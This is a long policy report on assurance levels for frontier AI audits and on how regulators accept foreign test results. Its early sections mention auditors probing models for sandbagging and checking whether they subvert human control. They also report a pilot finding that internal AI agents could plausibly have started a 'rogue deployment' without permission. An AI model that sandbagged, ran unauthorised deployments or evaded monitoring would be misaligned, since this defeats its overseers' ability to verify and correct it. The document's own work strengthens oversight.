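Level 2 auditors also repeat a sample of the developer's own tests and spend longer attacking the model. They use the model's internals to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in a test) and compare the model's statistical signature with that of the version customers receive. These checks should expose negligence, selective reporting and gaps between policy and practice in the areas sampled, but they could miss problems elsewhere or a sophisticated fraud. The auditors' conclusion might read: "We reproduced a sample of the developer's cyber tests, found no sign of sandbagging and confirmed that customers receive the version we tested. We assume that our samples were representative and that nobody set out to deceive us."

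By level 3, the auditors have spent years with the company. They monitor its models automatically, study their internals, and review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as they happen. They should detect most concealment, including any large undisclosed training run. The remaining danger is that someone has tampered with the monitoring or the hardware, or that several parties are colluding. The auditors could write: "It is highly likely that version 4.1 cannot give substantial help with a novel cyberattack. Computing records rule out an undisclosed training run above the agreed size, provided that our monitoring works as intended."

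At level 4, the auditors assume the developer is trying to cheat. Separate teams check the computer chips and cryptographic records, make unannounced visits, offer rewards to whistleblowers and attack the verification system. They should be able to find even a fairly small hidden training run, or a secret copy of the model without its safeguards. Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of could still defeat them. They might sign a statement such as "Our conclusion about version 4.1 would hold even if the developer had tried to deceive us by any method we know of."

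The higher levels do more to remove doubts about the developer than about the science. At any level, a skilled attacker may later find a prompt or a combination of tools that the auditors never tried, so even at level 4 an auditor should hesitate to sign off on the developer's unqualified claim that its model "cannot" do something.

### What auditors have tried so far

Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first level 1 audits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought, the unedited reasoning a model writes before it answers. The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly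 have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down.

This pilot looked at whole companies, as the higher levels require, but its one-month assessment window was closer to level 1. Companies could withdraw without METR disclosing it, so a reader cannot know whether another company took part and then left. Companies could also redact non-public information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

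In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four outside organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest, in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI could detect it. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let them use selected unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and talk to researchers. This access resembles level 2 in depth but not in breadth.

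The other assessments are narrower. METR will first study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

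NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the employee-level access OpenAI had promised in September. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that other researchers had warned the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. But Apollo has the right to say which questions it could not assess, which is close to the openness about the nature of evaluators' access that the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) had called for in September.

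Apollo has access to OpenAI's staff on the unusual condition that it publish what they tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so a foreign reader would at least know that something was missing.

None of these exercises clearly reaches level 2, which Brundage and colleagues had expected to be possible by mid-2026. More pilots may follow, including some by AVERI, the think tank Brundage introduces in *The Launch of AVERI*.

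### Is the scheme worth its cost?

Critics can fairly call the scheme expensive and, above level 2, unproven. Brundage and colleagues concede much of this. In January 2026 they judged level 3 very difficult at best and level 4 infeasible, and they call their descriptions of the levels preliminary sketches. They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They argue that most audits do not need the higher levels, which they would reserve for cases where a mistake would have very serious consequences or a company has strong reasons to cheat. They want pilots to start early so that the methods exist before anyone urgently needs them. Some methods, such as placing vetted auditors inside the company and rewarding whistleblowers, need no new technology.

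The reply is stronger on cost than on proof. A leading developer can afford a few million dollars a year, but a Kenyan regulator probably cannot, which is a reason for it to rely on an audit that somebody else has paid for. The estimates may be too low, however. The computing credits alone for METR's short Hugging Face investigation came to about $400,000, which is within the range for an entire level 1 audit. Automation might make audits cheaper, but Brundage and colleagues accept that the need for more thorough testing could cancel the savings.

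It is also unclear how much more a level 2 audit catches than a level 1 audit. The experiments by Goyal and colleagues give some reason for caution, since extra access helped greatly in some tasks, barely in others, and occasionally did harm. Researchers could test the levels by planting flaws in a model and giving several audit teams different amounts of access, as in the auditing game. Until they do, readers can infer more from an audit's level about how hard the auditors looked than about how likely they are to be right.

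### Right about a part, wrong about the whole

Auditors can also examine the wrong thing thoroughly. Brundage and colleagues describe four versions of the abstraction error, in which a correct finding about one part gives a false picture of the whole. All four are more dangerous when the audit's reader is in another country.

A developer usually has many models in use at once, including research versions, previews for partners and versions adapted for individual customers. An auditor may correctly conclude that the best-known model is well controlled but miss a riskier one running elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call this portfolio blindness. It can happen without any dishonesty, because auditors tend to examine whatever is easiest to see. Such an audit could easily mislead a German authority, since the auditor may never have examined the version sold in Germany. The authority also has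 less power than an American regulator to make a Californian company list its other models.

Configuration drift happens when a model runs with different settings from the ones the auditor tested. These settings include the model's standing instructions, its filters, the tools it may use and the rules that send some users to a different model. A developer may apply different settings to different groups of users, so a customer in Nairobi might not have the configuration tested in California. Settings may also change after the audit, and a foreign authority may need months to obtain a report, translate it and decide whether to accept it, which leaves more time for changes.

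A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model may refuse to write an attack program but help somebody who divides the task among several chats, or who builds the model into an agent that can run software. Conversely, good controls can keep a model with worrying abilities fairly safe. When products cross borders, companies often combine the parts outside the auditor's country. A Californian auditor can test the model, but the Munich firm combines it with its own software and applicants' data. The German authority therefore needs a separate test of the finished tool, however good the American audit was.

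Finally, a company may protect its public product with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but store the model's weights on computers that are much easier to break into. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the safeguards that the auditor tested, and can use it against a bank in Nairobi as easily as one in New York. Kenyan officials cannot inspect a developer's computers in California, and the developer has good reason to leave security details out of any report it sends abroad.

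### When a conclusion expires

The sample conclusions above apply to version 4.1 and may be wrong about version 4.2. Further training can give a model new abilities, and a new tool can let it carry out an attack it could previously only describe. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A conclusion can also go out of date when the model hasn't changed, because attackers find better prompts and build better software around the model.

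Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "live" certification, in which a conclusion remains valid only while its stated assumptions hold. Each certificate would name the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model, along with the changes that require a new review. When such a change occurs, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody has examined it. For the claim about cyberattacks, the record might look like this:

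| What the certificate records | Example | What would trigger a review |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | 4.1, with a digital fingerprint of its weights | Any further training |
| Safety settings | Cyber filter on, at a stated threshold | A looser threshold or a different filter |
| Tools and delivery | Text only, through the developer's own service | Permission to run code, or a copy in a customer's data centre |
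| Test methods | Attack methods known in November 2026 | Discovery of a much stronger method |
| Company practices | Release rules as followed in the last three launches | A serious incident or an exception to the rules |

Auditors could check some things more often than others. Brundage and colleagues suggest a thorough review once or twice a year of things that change slowly, such as company culture. Releases and incidents would trigger their own reviews, and software would continuously monitor the model's behaviour for changes. Other industries already do something similar. In aviation, for example, an organisation must apply to amend its approval if changes mean it no longer meets the requirements.

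AI developers change their products far more often, and experts have not agreed which changes are large enough to matter. A certificate suspended after every small edit would rarely be valid, but one suspended only for a new model would stay valid even if the developer quietly relaxed a filter. An auditor could start with a strict list of changes that suspend the certificate, then drop those that repeatedly prove harmless.

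A foreign authority might be able to do some of this monitoring itself. Researchers are developing ways to detect changes in a model's weights from its answers alone, so a Kenyan regulator could use these methods with an ordinary customer account. But their limits are still unclear, and there has been little research on detecting changes to filters or standing instructions.

### What a foreign authority needs besides the verdict

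If the German authority receives only the word "pass", it cannot tell whether the auditors examined the model for three weeks or the company for three years. It needs to know the assurance level, the scope, the model version and the conditions under which the conclusion expires. The scope should include what the auditors left out and why, because running out of time is less worrying than a developer's refusal to open its records.

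Goyal and colleagues recommend that audit rules specify data and computing power as well as the level of access. Two level 1 audits with the same access could differ greatly if one team sent the model 500 requests and the other sent 50,000.

With this information, the German authority can decide how far to rely on the audit. It might accept a level 1 report as background when it examines the hiring tool, but require level 2 for a model that helps run a power grid. Authorities can also see which tests to add. If the American auditors tested only in English, a Kenyan authority would know to spend its limited budget on testing in Swahili.

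The authority may not receive the full report, though. Brundage and colleagues would let some regulators see it and give other relevant government bodies a lightly redacted version, but it is unclear what a foreign regulator would receive. The public summary, which would cover the scope, level and conclusions, should therefore also state the model version and the expiry conditions. A developer could usually publish these without revealing anything valuable.

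## How do other industries come to accept foreign test results?

A German authority can read every detail of an American audit and still not know whether the auditor was competent. Regulators of radios, medicines and aircraft have the same problem with foreign tests. They usually rely on somebody who has already judged the foreign laboratory, and rarely judge it themselves.

### The chain behind a certificate

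Suppose a Californian company wants to sell a Wi-Fi router in Germany. A written standard specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what result is good enough. A laboratory then tests the router. The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for laboratories' competence, including trained staff, calibrated instruments and records that would let someone else repeat the work. If the router needs a certificate, a certifier that follows ISO/IEC 17065 reviews the results and decides whether to grant one. Certifiers that check a company's management practices rather than its products follow ISO/IEC 17021-1.

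A national accreditation body, such as DAkkS in Germany, checks the laboratory and the certifier. Its assessors visit, watch the staff at work and list the methods the laboratory has mastered, since a laboratory that measures radio interference well may know nothing about batteries. Accreditation bodies also check each other against their own standard, ISO/IEC 17011. Assessors from other countries read a body's files and watch it assess a laboratory. Regional associations organise this peer evaluation and, according to IAAC's *International recognition*, are themselves evaluated every four years. The system relies on accreditors vouching for each other, with no higher authority above them.

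Until the end of 2025, ILAC ran the worldwide arrangement for laboratories and inspection bodies, and IAF ran the one for certifiers. Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026) replaced both on 1 January. Its single recognition arrangement covers everything the two older ones did, and existing accreditations remain valid. The Spanish accreditation body, ENAC, counts 156 accreditation bodies among the new organisation's first members, and UKAS's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launches as Global ACI* gives the number of countries as 142. The new organisation would now decide on any extension of the worldwide arrangement to AI.

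Kuch and Kirmes argue that the existing system of accredited testing and certification can cover AI. A laboratory could test a dataset or a model under ISO/IEC 17025, and a certifier could assess the whole system under ISO/IEC 17065. However, they find that suitable test methods are missing. A developer can test its model in whatever way helps its engineers, but an accredited laboratory needs a method that works on many different systems and produces the same result in other laboratories. They suggest that laboratories may need artificial reference datasets with known properties, much as they use a known weight to check a scale. Accreditation is further along for management systems, because certifiers can already be accredited to certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001.

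### Promises between accreditors and promises between governments

Accreditors who join the worldwide arrangement promise to treat each other's accreditations as equivalent to their own. The arrangement is voluntary and does not bind governments, so a German regulator need not accept the Californian laboratory's report, even if a German shop does. The European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision authorising the opening of negotiations* (2019) explains that certifiers outside the EU can certify products against EU law only if an international agreement allows it.

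Such a treaty is called a mutual recognition agreement. Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans (2016), in *The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation*, found more than 130 of these agreements and stressed that most concede little. Under most of them, the importing country keeps its own rules and accepts only that certain foreign bodies can check products against them.

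Only two arrangements go much further, one within the EU and one between Australia and New Zealand. A company that can legally sell a product in Australia can generally sell it in New Zealand too, even if the rules differ. The two countries still exempt some products, including road vehicles and hazardous substances. They have had a preferential trade agreement since 1922, so Germany and Kenya, for example, could hardly copy this model quickly. The EU's trade agreement with Canada is a more practical model, in which governments accept results from each other's certifiers based on their accreditation.

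The WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* is meant to keep product rules and testing from unnecessarily obstructing trade. Under Article 6, members should accept foreign results whenever possible, even if the foreign procedure differs from their own, provided they are satisfied that it gives equivalent assurance. ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* notes that Article 6 mentions accreditation as a way to verify a foreign body's competence, and that under Article 9 members should adopt international systems of conformity assessment where practicable. The WTO encourages members to negotiate recognition agreements but does not oblige them to conclude any.

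A German authority with real doubts about an American AI audit could therefore refuse it. The agreement also covers only goods. An AI model that customers use over the internet may count as a service, and services fall under separate WTO rules.

### What exactly does the other side accept?

The main examples below run roughly from the least reliance on foreigners to the most.

| Arrangement | What an authority accepts from abroad | What it still decides |
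|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Single Audit Program | A report on how a manufacturer runs its factory and quality controls | Whether to allow the device |
| EU–US annex on medicine factories, 2017 | The other regulator's inspection report | Whether to approve the medicine or act against the maker |
| Common Criteria | A certificate that an IT product passed a security evaluation of limited depth | Whether that is secure enough for its own use |
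| EU–US agreement, 1998 | A foreign body's finding that a product meets the importer's rules | The rules themselves, and any recall |
| EU–US aviation safety agreement | Much of the other regulator's examination of an aircraft design | How much to re-examine, and the final approval |
| EU certificates for medical devices | A certificate from any EU notified body, which opens the whole EU market | Whether to act against the device later |

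The two disasters described below, the Boeing 737 MAX and the PIP breast implants, happened under the last two arrangements. They show that a mistake made in one country can harm people in many others, though two cases can't prove that deep reliance is dangerous.

### The EU–US agreement of 1998

Business leaders wanted "one standard, one test, accepted everywhere", which some estimated would save more than $1.5 billion. After four years of negotiation, the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's checks in six sectors. Correia de Brito and colleagues found that the agreement was still working in only two of them in 2016, and that those two covered about a fifth of the trade negotiators had expected it to cover.

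Those two were telecommunications equipment and electromagnetic compatibility, which concerns whether devices interfere with each other. Telecoms companies were building a global market on international standards, and delays were expensive because parts crossed borders several times. Recognition for recreational boats also worked from 2000 until it lapsed in 2006, after the EU added noise and emission requirements that the agreement did not cover.

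The US and the EU never began recognizing each other's electrical safety tests under the agreement. The EU already let American manufacturers declare that their own products complied, while European exporters needed approval from laboratories that satisfied OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. Fifteen EU countries submitted applications for laboratories, largely in languages other than English. OSHA rejected several applications as incomplete and insisted on visiting laboratories itself, although the agreement gave that task to European authorities. Correia de Brito and colleagues also report that American manufacturers of electrical goods opposed recognition because OSHA's system protected them from foreign competition.

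Work on medical devices and medicine factories also stalled. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wanted to examine each EU country's laws and inspectors, and complained that it lacked an adequate budget for the work. Its caution was defensible, since an FDA official could not tell from an EU directive how well a Greek or Danish inspector worked. But the task was possible, since Canada evaluated the same fifteen systems in less time than the Americans had available.

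In TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), consumer groups objected that the device annex handed a public regulator's duties to private bodies in another country. They also feared that such agreements would make standards harder to improve, because each side would be tied to the other's procedures.

The *Agreement on Mutual Recognition* (1998) included sensible safeguards. Either side could challenge a certifier's competence in writing, and could have the certifier suspended if a joint committee failed to settle the matter within days. Regulators could still remove a dangerous product at once, but had to explain why within 15 days. Each side also had to give 60 days' notice of most changes to its rules. Recognition did not extend to third countries, so the EU did not have to accept a Kenyan laboratory just because the United States did.

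These provisions could not make unwilling regulators cooperate. In 2004 the European Commission concluded that it was not worth negotiating more agreements of this type unless the two sides had first aligned their rules. An agreement on marine equipment that year was much easier because both sides already followed the International Maritime Organisation's requirements. Correia de Brito and colleagues note that recognition is easiest for lightly regulated products, but governments often let manufacturers of those products certify themselves, which leaves little to recognise.

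### Medicine factories, at the second attempt

The medicines annex eventually succeeded after regulators spent years watching each other work. The FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2023) describes how, in 2014, the EU invited American officials to observe its internal audits of national regulators. The audits used 78 indicators and included visits to factories with the inspectors under review. The FDA then assessed each authority itself, reading inspection reports, training records and rules on conflicts of interest. An authority did not need procedures identical to the FDA's to be found "capable".

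The two sides adopted a new annex in 2017, and EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) lists when the FDA recognised each country. For human medicines, France and Italy were among the first, in November 2017, and Slovakia was the last, in July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement. The FDA finished the equivalent work for veterinary medicines on 29 May 2026.

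Recognition can be partial. According to the FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement*, Malta's recognition excludes sterile human medicines, and Slovakia's covers only certain chemical ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. An AI institute could likewise gain recognition for cybersecurity tests but not for biological ones.

The EU and the United States rarely repeat each other's routine inspections of drug factories, and importers of American medicines can skip retesting in the EU if the manufacturer has done the required tests in the United States. Since October 2025, EU authorities have also been able to rely on FDA inspections in third countries, so an FDA report on a factory in India, for example, may make a separate EU inspection unnecessary.

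Both sides may still inspect anywhere, and they can respond differently to the same facts. The FDA might send a warning letter, while a European authority declares the factory non-compliant and keeps its products off the market. Regulators have to share detailed reports so that each can make its own decision. In 2012, Congress first allowed the FDA to give foreign governments certain trade secrets without the company's consent, but only if those governments could show that they would protect the information. AI institutes would probably need similar powers to exchange full audit reports.

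### Why Common Criteria recognition stops at the lower levels

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products such as firewalls and smart cards. The standard has seven assurance levels, and each higher level requires the evaluator to examine the product more thoroughly. Around thirty countries have agreed to accept each other's certificates. The agreement once covered certificates up to level 4, but in 2014 the members lowered the general limit to level 2, with an exception for product types that have an internationally agreed set of security requirements and tests.

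The members wanted results that other laboratories could compare and reproduce. A shallow evaluation consists largely of set checks, but a deeper one depends more on the evaluator's skill and persistence in looking for weaknesses. Two laboratories can both claim level 4 after attacks of quite different quality. Evaluators also begin to examine source code at level 4, and governments buying equipment to protect state secrets often prefer to trust their own experts with that code.

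Some European countries have accepted each other's certificates at higher levels, especially for smart cards. Their specialists had worked together for years on how to attack the cards and score the difficulty of each attack. This suggests that cooperation can raise the highest level countries will accept, but only for one kind of product at a time.

This is discouraging for AI, because the audits a foreign authority would most like to use, those at levels 3 and 4, depend most on expert judgement and on information that developers and governments want to keep secret. Recognition would more plausibly begin with short, standardised tests that an authority could almost run itself.

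### One audit for five regulators

The Medical Device Single Audit Program avoids some of the problems of 1998. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States launched it fully in 2017 after a three-year pilot. An approved auditing organisation visits a manufacturer once and checks it against both ISO 13485, the international standard for quality management in medical devices, and each country's additional rules. All the participating regulators can use the report.

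The regulators assess the auditing organisations together and accompany them on some audits. Auditors grade each fault by seriousness and must tell the regulators within five working days if they find the most serious kinds or suspect fraud. Canada requires these audits for all but the lowest-risk devices. The FDA generally accepts them in place of its routine inspections, but still investigates suspected problems itself. Each country keeps its own rules and relies only on auditors it can supervise.

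This model would suit the Munich hiring tool better than a treaty in which Germany and Kenya accepted each other's whole systems. One auditor could check the tool against a common standard and add a short Kenyan section, including tests on Kenyan CVs. But a familiar weakness of the model is that the manufacturer chooses and pays the auditing organisation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Under the EU–US aviation safety agreement, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) can concentrate on selected parts of an American aircraft and accept the findings of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on the rest. Both agencies approved the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. The FAA, however, had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees authorised to act on its behalf, so EASA was relying partly on Boeing to keep European passengers safe.

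The aircraft had new flight-control software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. MCAS contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, later found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as a complete and integrated function. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that the FAA had supervised it poorly.

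EASA grounded the aircraft on 12 March 2019, one day before the FAA did. It then checked the repair itself instead of relying on the FAA's assessment. It reviewed the flight controls, including parts it had previously left to the FAA, and carried out its own test flights. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told the European Parliament that the agency would review American designs more independently in future.

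The agreement survived, and it would be wasteful for Europe to repeat every American test. EASA mainly became less willing to let American regulators decide which parts needed a second review. AI authorities should be wary of leaving that decision to a foreign auditor, who may also rely on the developer's account of which systems are dangerous.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, relied on European certification from TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, to sell breast implants across Europe and beyond. For years, PIP filled many of them with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusually high number of ruptures. About 300,000 women in some 65 countries had received PIP implants.

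TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times in about ten years, always with advance notice, so the company could hide the evidence. It mainly checked documents and the quality system and did not test the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old rules to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records, although they had to act if they saw signs of a problem. French and German courts disagreed about TÜV Rheinland's liability, so women who had relied on the certificate could not count on the same legal remedy in both countries.

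The FDA had already inspected PIP's factory in 2000 and issued a letter listing serious manufacturing faults. The letter concerned saline implants rather than the silicone ones, and the inspectors did not discover the later fraud. Still, the letter was a reason to look harder at the company, and PIP continued to sell implants in Europe for another decade.

Since then, the EU has required notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years, and experts from other EU countries help assess the notified bodies. These changes partly address consumer groups' 2001 objections to private certification. The PIP case suggests caution about ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, because PIP could show its auditors an orderly quality system.

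### The conditions for recognition, and where AI stands

The successful arrangements share five features, and the failures usually lacked at least one of them. AI meets few of these conditions so far.

| Condition | Evidence from other industries | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A stable common standard | Marine equipment succeeded under shared rules; recognition for boats lapsed when EU rules changed | Partly met: ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, but tests of models have few agreed methods or pass marks |
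| Comparable competence | The FDA assessed every EU authority before relying on it | Partly met: accreditors check management-system certifiers, but frontier evaluators mostly vouch for themselves |
| Inspection of the other side's inspectors | Observed audits rescued the medicines annex; nobody caught TÜV Rheinland's weak checks in time | Largely unmet: an "auditor of auditors" for frontier AI is still a proposal |
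| Exchange of failures | Device auditors must report serious faults to all five regulators; an American warning did not stop PIP | Largely unmet: some reports become public, often after the developer has redacted them |
| A right to suspend | EASA grounded the 737 MAX without waiting for the FAA | Mostly met in law, but hard to use if nobody reports changes to the model |

The right to suspend is the easiest condition to meet because few authorities have promised to accept foreign AI audits. A German regulator that stops trusting an American auditor can ignore its reports. If Germany promised to accept them, it would need clear grounds for suspension and a quick procedure, as in the 1998 agreement. It would also have to decide what happens to products already on the market.

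A stable standard is the hardest condition to meet. Radio interference means the same thing this year as last year, but a test of a model's hacking ability may be out of date in a few months. Authorities could fix the procedure and update the test questions, which would keep the tests relevant but make results from different years harder to compare. They could probably agree on some fixed tests much sooner for narrower systems, such as hiring tools.

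Correia de Brito and colleagues argue that recognition is easier in new fields, where regulators are not yet attached to their own procedures, which is a reason to start early. But they also describe a circular problem in which regulators hesitate to cooperate until they trust each other, and build that trust mainly by cooperating. The FDA and its European counterparts got past this by observing each other's inspections before either had to rely on them. German and American AI testers could do the same on a small scale, with one team observing the other's tests and reading its records, long before their governments sign an agreement.

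## Which AI audits does the law already recognise across borders?

If a notified body in one EU country certifies an AI system, the certificate is valid in all the others. Legal recognition across borders is otherwise rare. EU law has a procedure for accepting assessors from non-EU countries, but apparently no agreement yet applies it to AI. Elsewhere, developers can often cite foreign tests in making their own case to a regulator, but the regulator need not accept the tester's conclusion.

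### When EU law requires an outsider

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk for one of two reasons. Its use may appear in Annex III, a list of sensitive areas that includes hiring, education and biometrics. Or it may be part of a product, such as a medical device or a toy, that falls under one of the older safety laws in Annex I.

Biometric systems are the only uses in Annex III that can require assessment by a notified body. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a company that sells an emotion-recognition system may check it internally if it has fully applied harmonised standards, the European technical standards that the EU accepts as a way to show compliance. If the standards do not exist, or the company has applied only some of them, it must generally use a notified body. For every other use in Annex III, the company checks its own system. The Commission could extend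 outside assessment to those uses, but must first consider how well internal checks work and whether there are enough notified bodies.

The Munich firm therefore assesses its hiring tool internally. It compares its quality system and technical documents with the Act's requirements, then signs a declaration that the tool complies. It can include an American laboratory's bias tests in those documents, but only as support for its own case that the tool complies. A German authority that later inspects the file can decide how much weight to give them.

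The law also gives the firm in Munich a way to get evidence about the Californian model. The developer must agree in writing to give the firm the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, added fines for companies that break this duty. The information could include an audit report, but the law does not require one, so the developer might send only a summary.

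According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the company's quality management system and the product's technical documentation. It can also see the training data, demand further tests and run its own. If every other reasonable method fails, it can request access to the trained model and its parameters, so EU law allows something close to white-box access.

The company may usually choose any notified body in the EU, but for biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities, a public authority takes the notified body's place. The certificate lasts up to four years for a biometric system and up to five for a product, unless somebody substantially modifies the system first. This is probably the strongest legal recognition of AI audits between countries. It depends on the countries sharing a law, a court and a procedure for designating assessors,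 which Germany does not share with California or Kenya.

AI inside products follows the assessment procedure in the relevant product law. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) object in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that those laws classify products by older dangers and can overlook the risks that AI adds. If a product does not need third-party assessment under its own law, the AI inside it does not count as high-risk on that ground, however unpredictable it is. Jacobs and colleagues work for DAkkS, the German accreditation body, so they may be inclined to favour accredited outside assessors. But their objection is sound, and the 2026 regulation does little to address it. It confirms that manufacturers may still assess their own products where the product law allows this, provided they apply harmonised standards that also cover the AI requirements.

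### Foreign assessors need an agreement

A notified body must be established in an EU country. According to the European Commission's *Article 39* page, the only exception is for a body from a country that has an agreement with the EU. That body must also meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. An American laboratory that meets every technical requirement therefore cannot certify a system for the EU market until the EU and the United States have such an agreement.

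The Act's Recital 127, as given on the European Commission's *Recital 127* page, links such agreements to the EU's WTO commitments and says the Commission should actively pursue them. A recital explains a law's purpose but does not itself create rights, so the American laboratory could not use this one to demand recognition.

In a 2023 survey, the European Commission listed EU recognition agreements with Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Switzerland and the United States. These agreements cover specific products and practices, according to an OECD list. Japan's covers electrical products, radio and telecommunications equipment, and good practice in laboratories and medicine factories. New Zealand's includes machinery, medical devices and pressure equipment. All the agreements are older than the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, and there is no sign that the EU has since extended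 any of them to cover it. In August 2025, the EU and the United States promised to make conformity assessment easier in "additional industrial sectors", but did not name AI among them.

The Swiss agreement with the EU shows how valuable recognition can be and how a political dispute can disrupt it. *The MRA between Switzerland and the EU*, from the Swiss economics ministry (SECO), says the agreement covers 20 product sectors and about three-quarters of Swiss industrial exports to the EU. Such agreements refer to particular laws, so both sides have to update them when those laws change. When new EU rules on medical devices took effect in May 2021, Switzerland and the EU were in a wider political dispute and did not update the chapter on devices. Swiss manufacturers lost their easy access to the EU market, although Swiss assessors were as competent as before. An AI agreement would need updates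 much more often, which would give politicians more chances to delay it.

AI in machinery may offer a quicker route to cross-border recognition. Under the 2026 regulation, machinery no longer has to meet the AI Act's requirements directly. Instead, the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. Switzerland and New Zealand already have agreements with the EU that cover machinery. If the parties update those agreements to match the new machinery law, Swiss or New Zealand assessors might be able to check the AI in a machine without a separate agreement on AI.

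For the Munich hiring tool, however, a mutual recognition agreement would change almost nothing. As ECIPE's *How Important are Mutual Recognition Agreements for Trade Facilitation?* points out, these agreements help exporters when the destination country requires third-party assessment. The EU does not require it for hiring tools. An American firm that makes a similar tool can sign the same declaration as its rival in Munich, although it must appoint a representative in the EU. An agreement would matter for biometric systems and for some AI in products, such as software that helps doctors read scans.

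### Working without an agreement

Foreign assessors can already do some of this work if they set up a company in the EU and apply for designation there. The British Standards Institution did this for other products when Brexit ended the recognition of British notified bodies, and now certifies medical devices for the EU market through a Dutch subsidiary. A notified body can also subcontract particular tasks to a laboratory that meets the Act's requirements, if the company under assessment agrees. In both cases the EU relies on a body that its own authorities can inspect and sanction.

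An assessor also has to show that it understands the kind of AI it assesses. Under the 2026 regulation, EU countries describe each notified body's competence with a list of codes. Eleven refer to product laws, three to kinds of biometric system and eight to types of technology, including one for generative AI and another for emerging technologies such as AI agents. A body that can assess a system for reading X-rays may therefore have no authority to assess a chatbot. Europe could use the same codes in an agreement with another country, for example to accept its assessors for medical images but not for generative AI. The FDA's partial recognition of the Slovak and Maltese medicine inspectors is similar.

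The regulation also changes who arranges some of the assessments. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI, now supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms. If one of these systems needs third-party assessment, the company applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away if that body performs badly. This removes much of the company's power to pick a lenient assessor, but the company still pays the notified body directly.

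The AI Office would not supervise the Munich tool, because the Munich firm built it on somebody else's model. The office would generally supervise a hiring tool that the Californian developer made itself. It could order the developer to provide access to that tool and could appoint independent experts and auditors to help. The provision does not require those experts to be European, so an American or Kenyan specialist might be able to take part in an EU investigation even though neither could certify a product.

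### Late standards and later deadlines

The standards meant to make this workable are late. The Commission asked the European standards bodies to write them in 2023 and originally expected them in 2025. No draft went out for public comment until October 2025, when the bodies released one on quality management. In July 2026 the European Union gave the delay in standards, guidance and national authorities as its reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems.

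| Date | What happens under the amended AI Act |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The 2026 regulation enters into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules begin for high-risk uses in Annex III, including hiring, 16 months later than planned |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under older product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI in products, a year later than planned |
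| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must also comply |

The delay affects recognition in two ways. Without harmonised standards, a company that makes a biometric system cannot choose to assess it internally, so more of these systems would need assessment by a notified body. American and European laboratories also lack the detailed common requirements, such as acceptable error rates, needed to compare their results.

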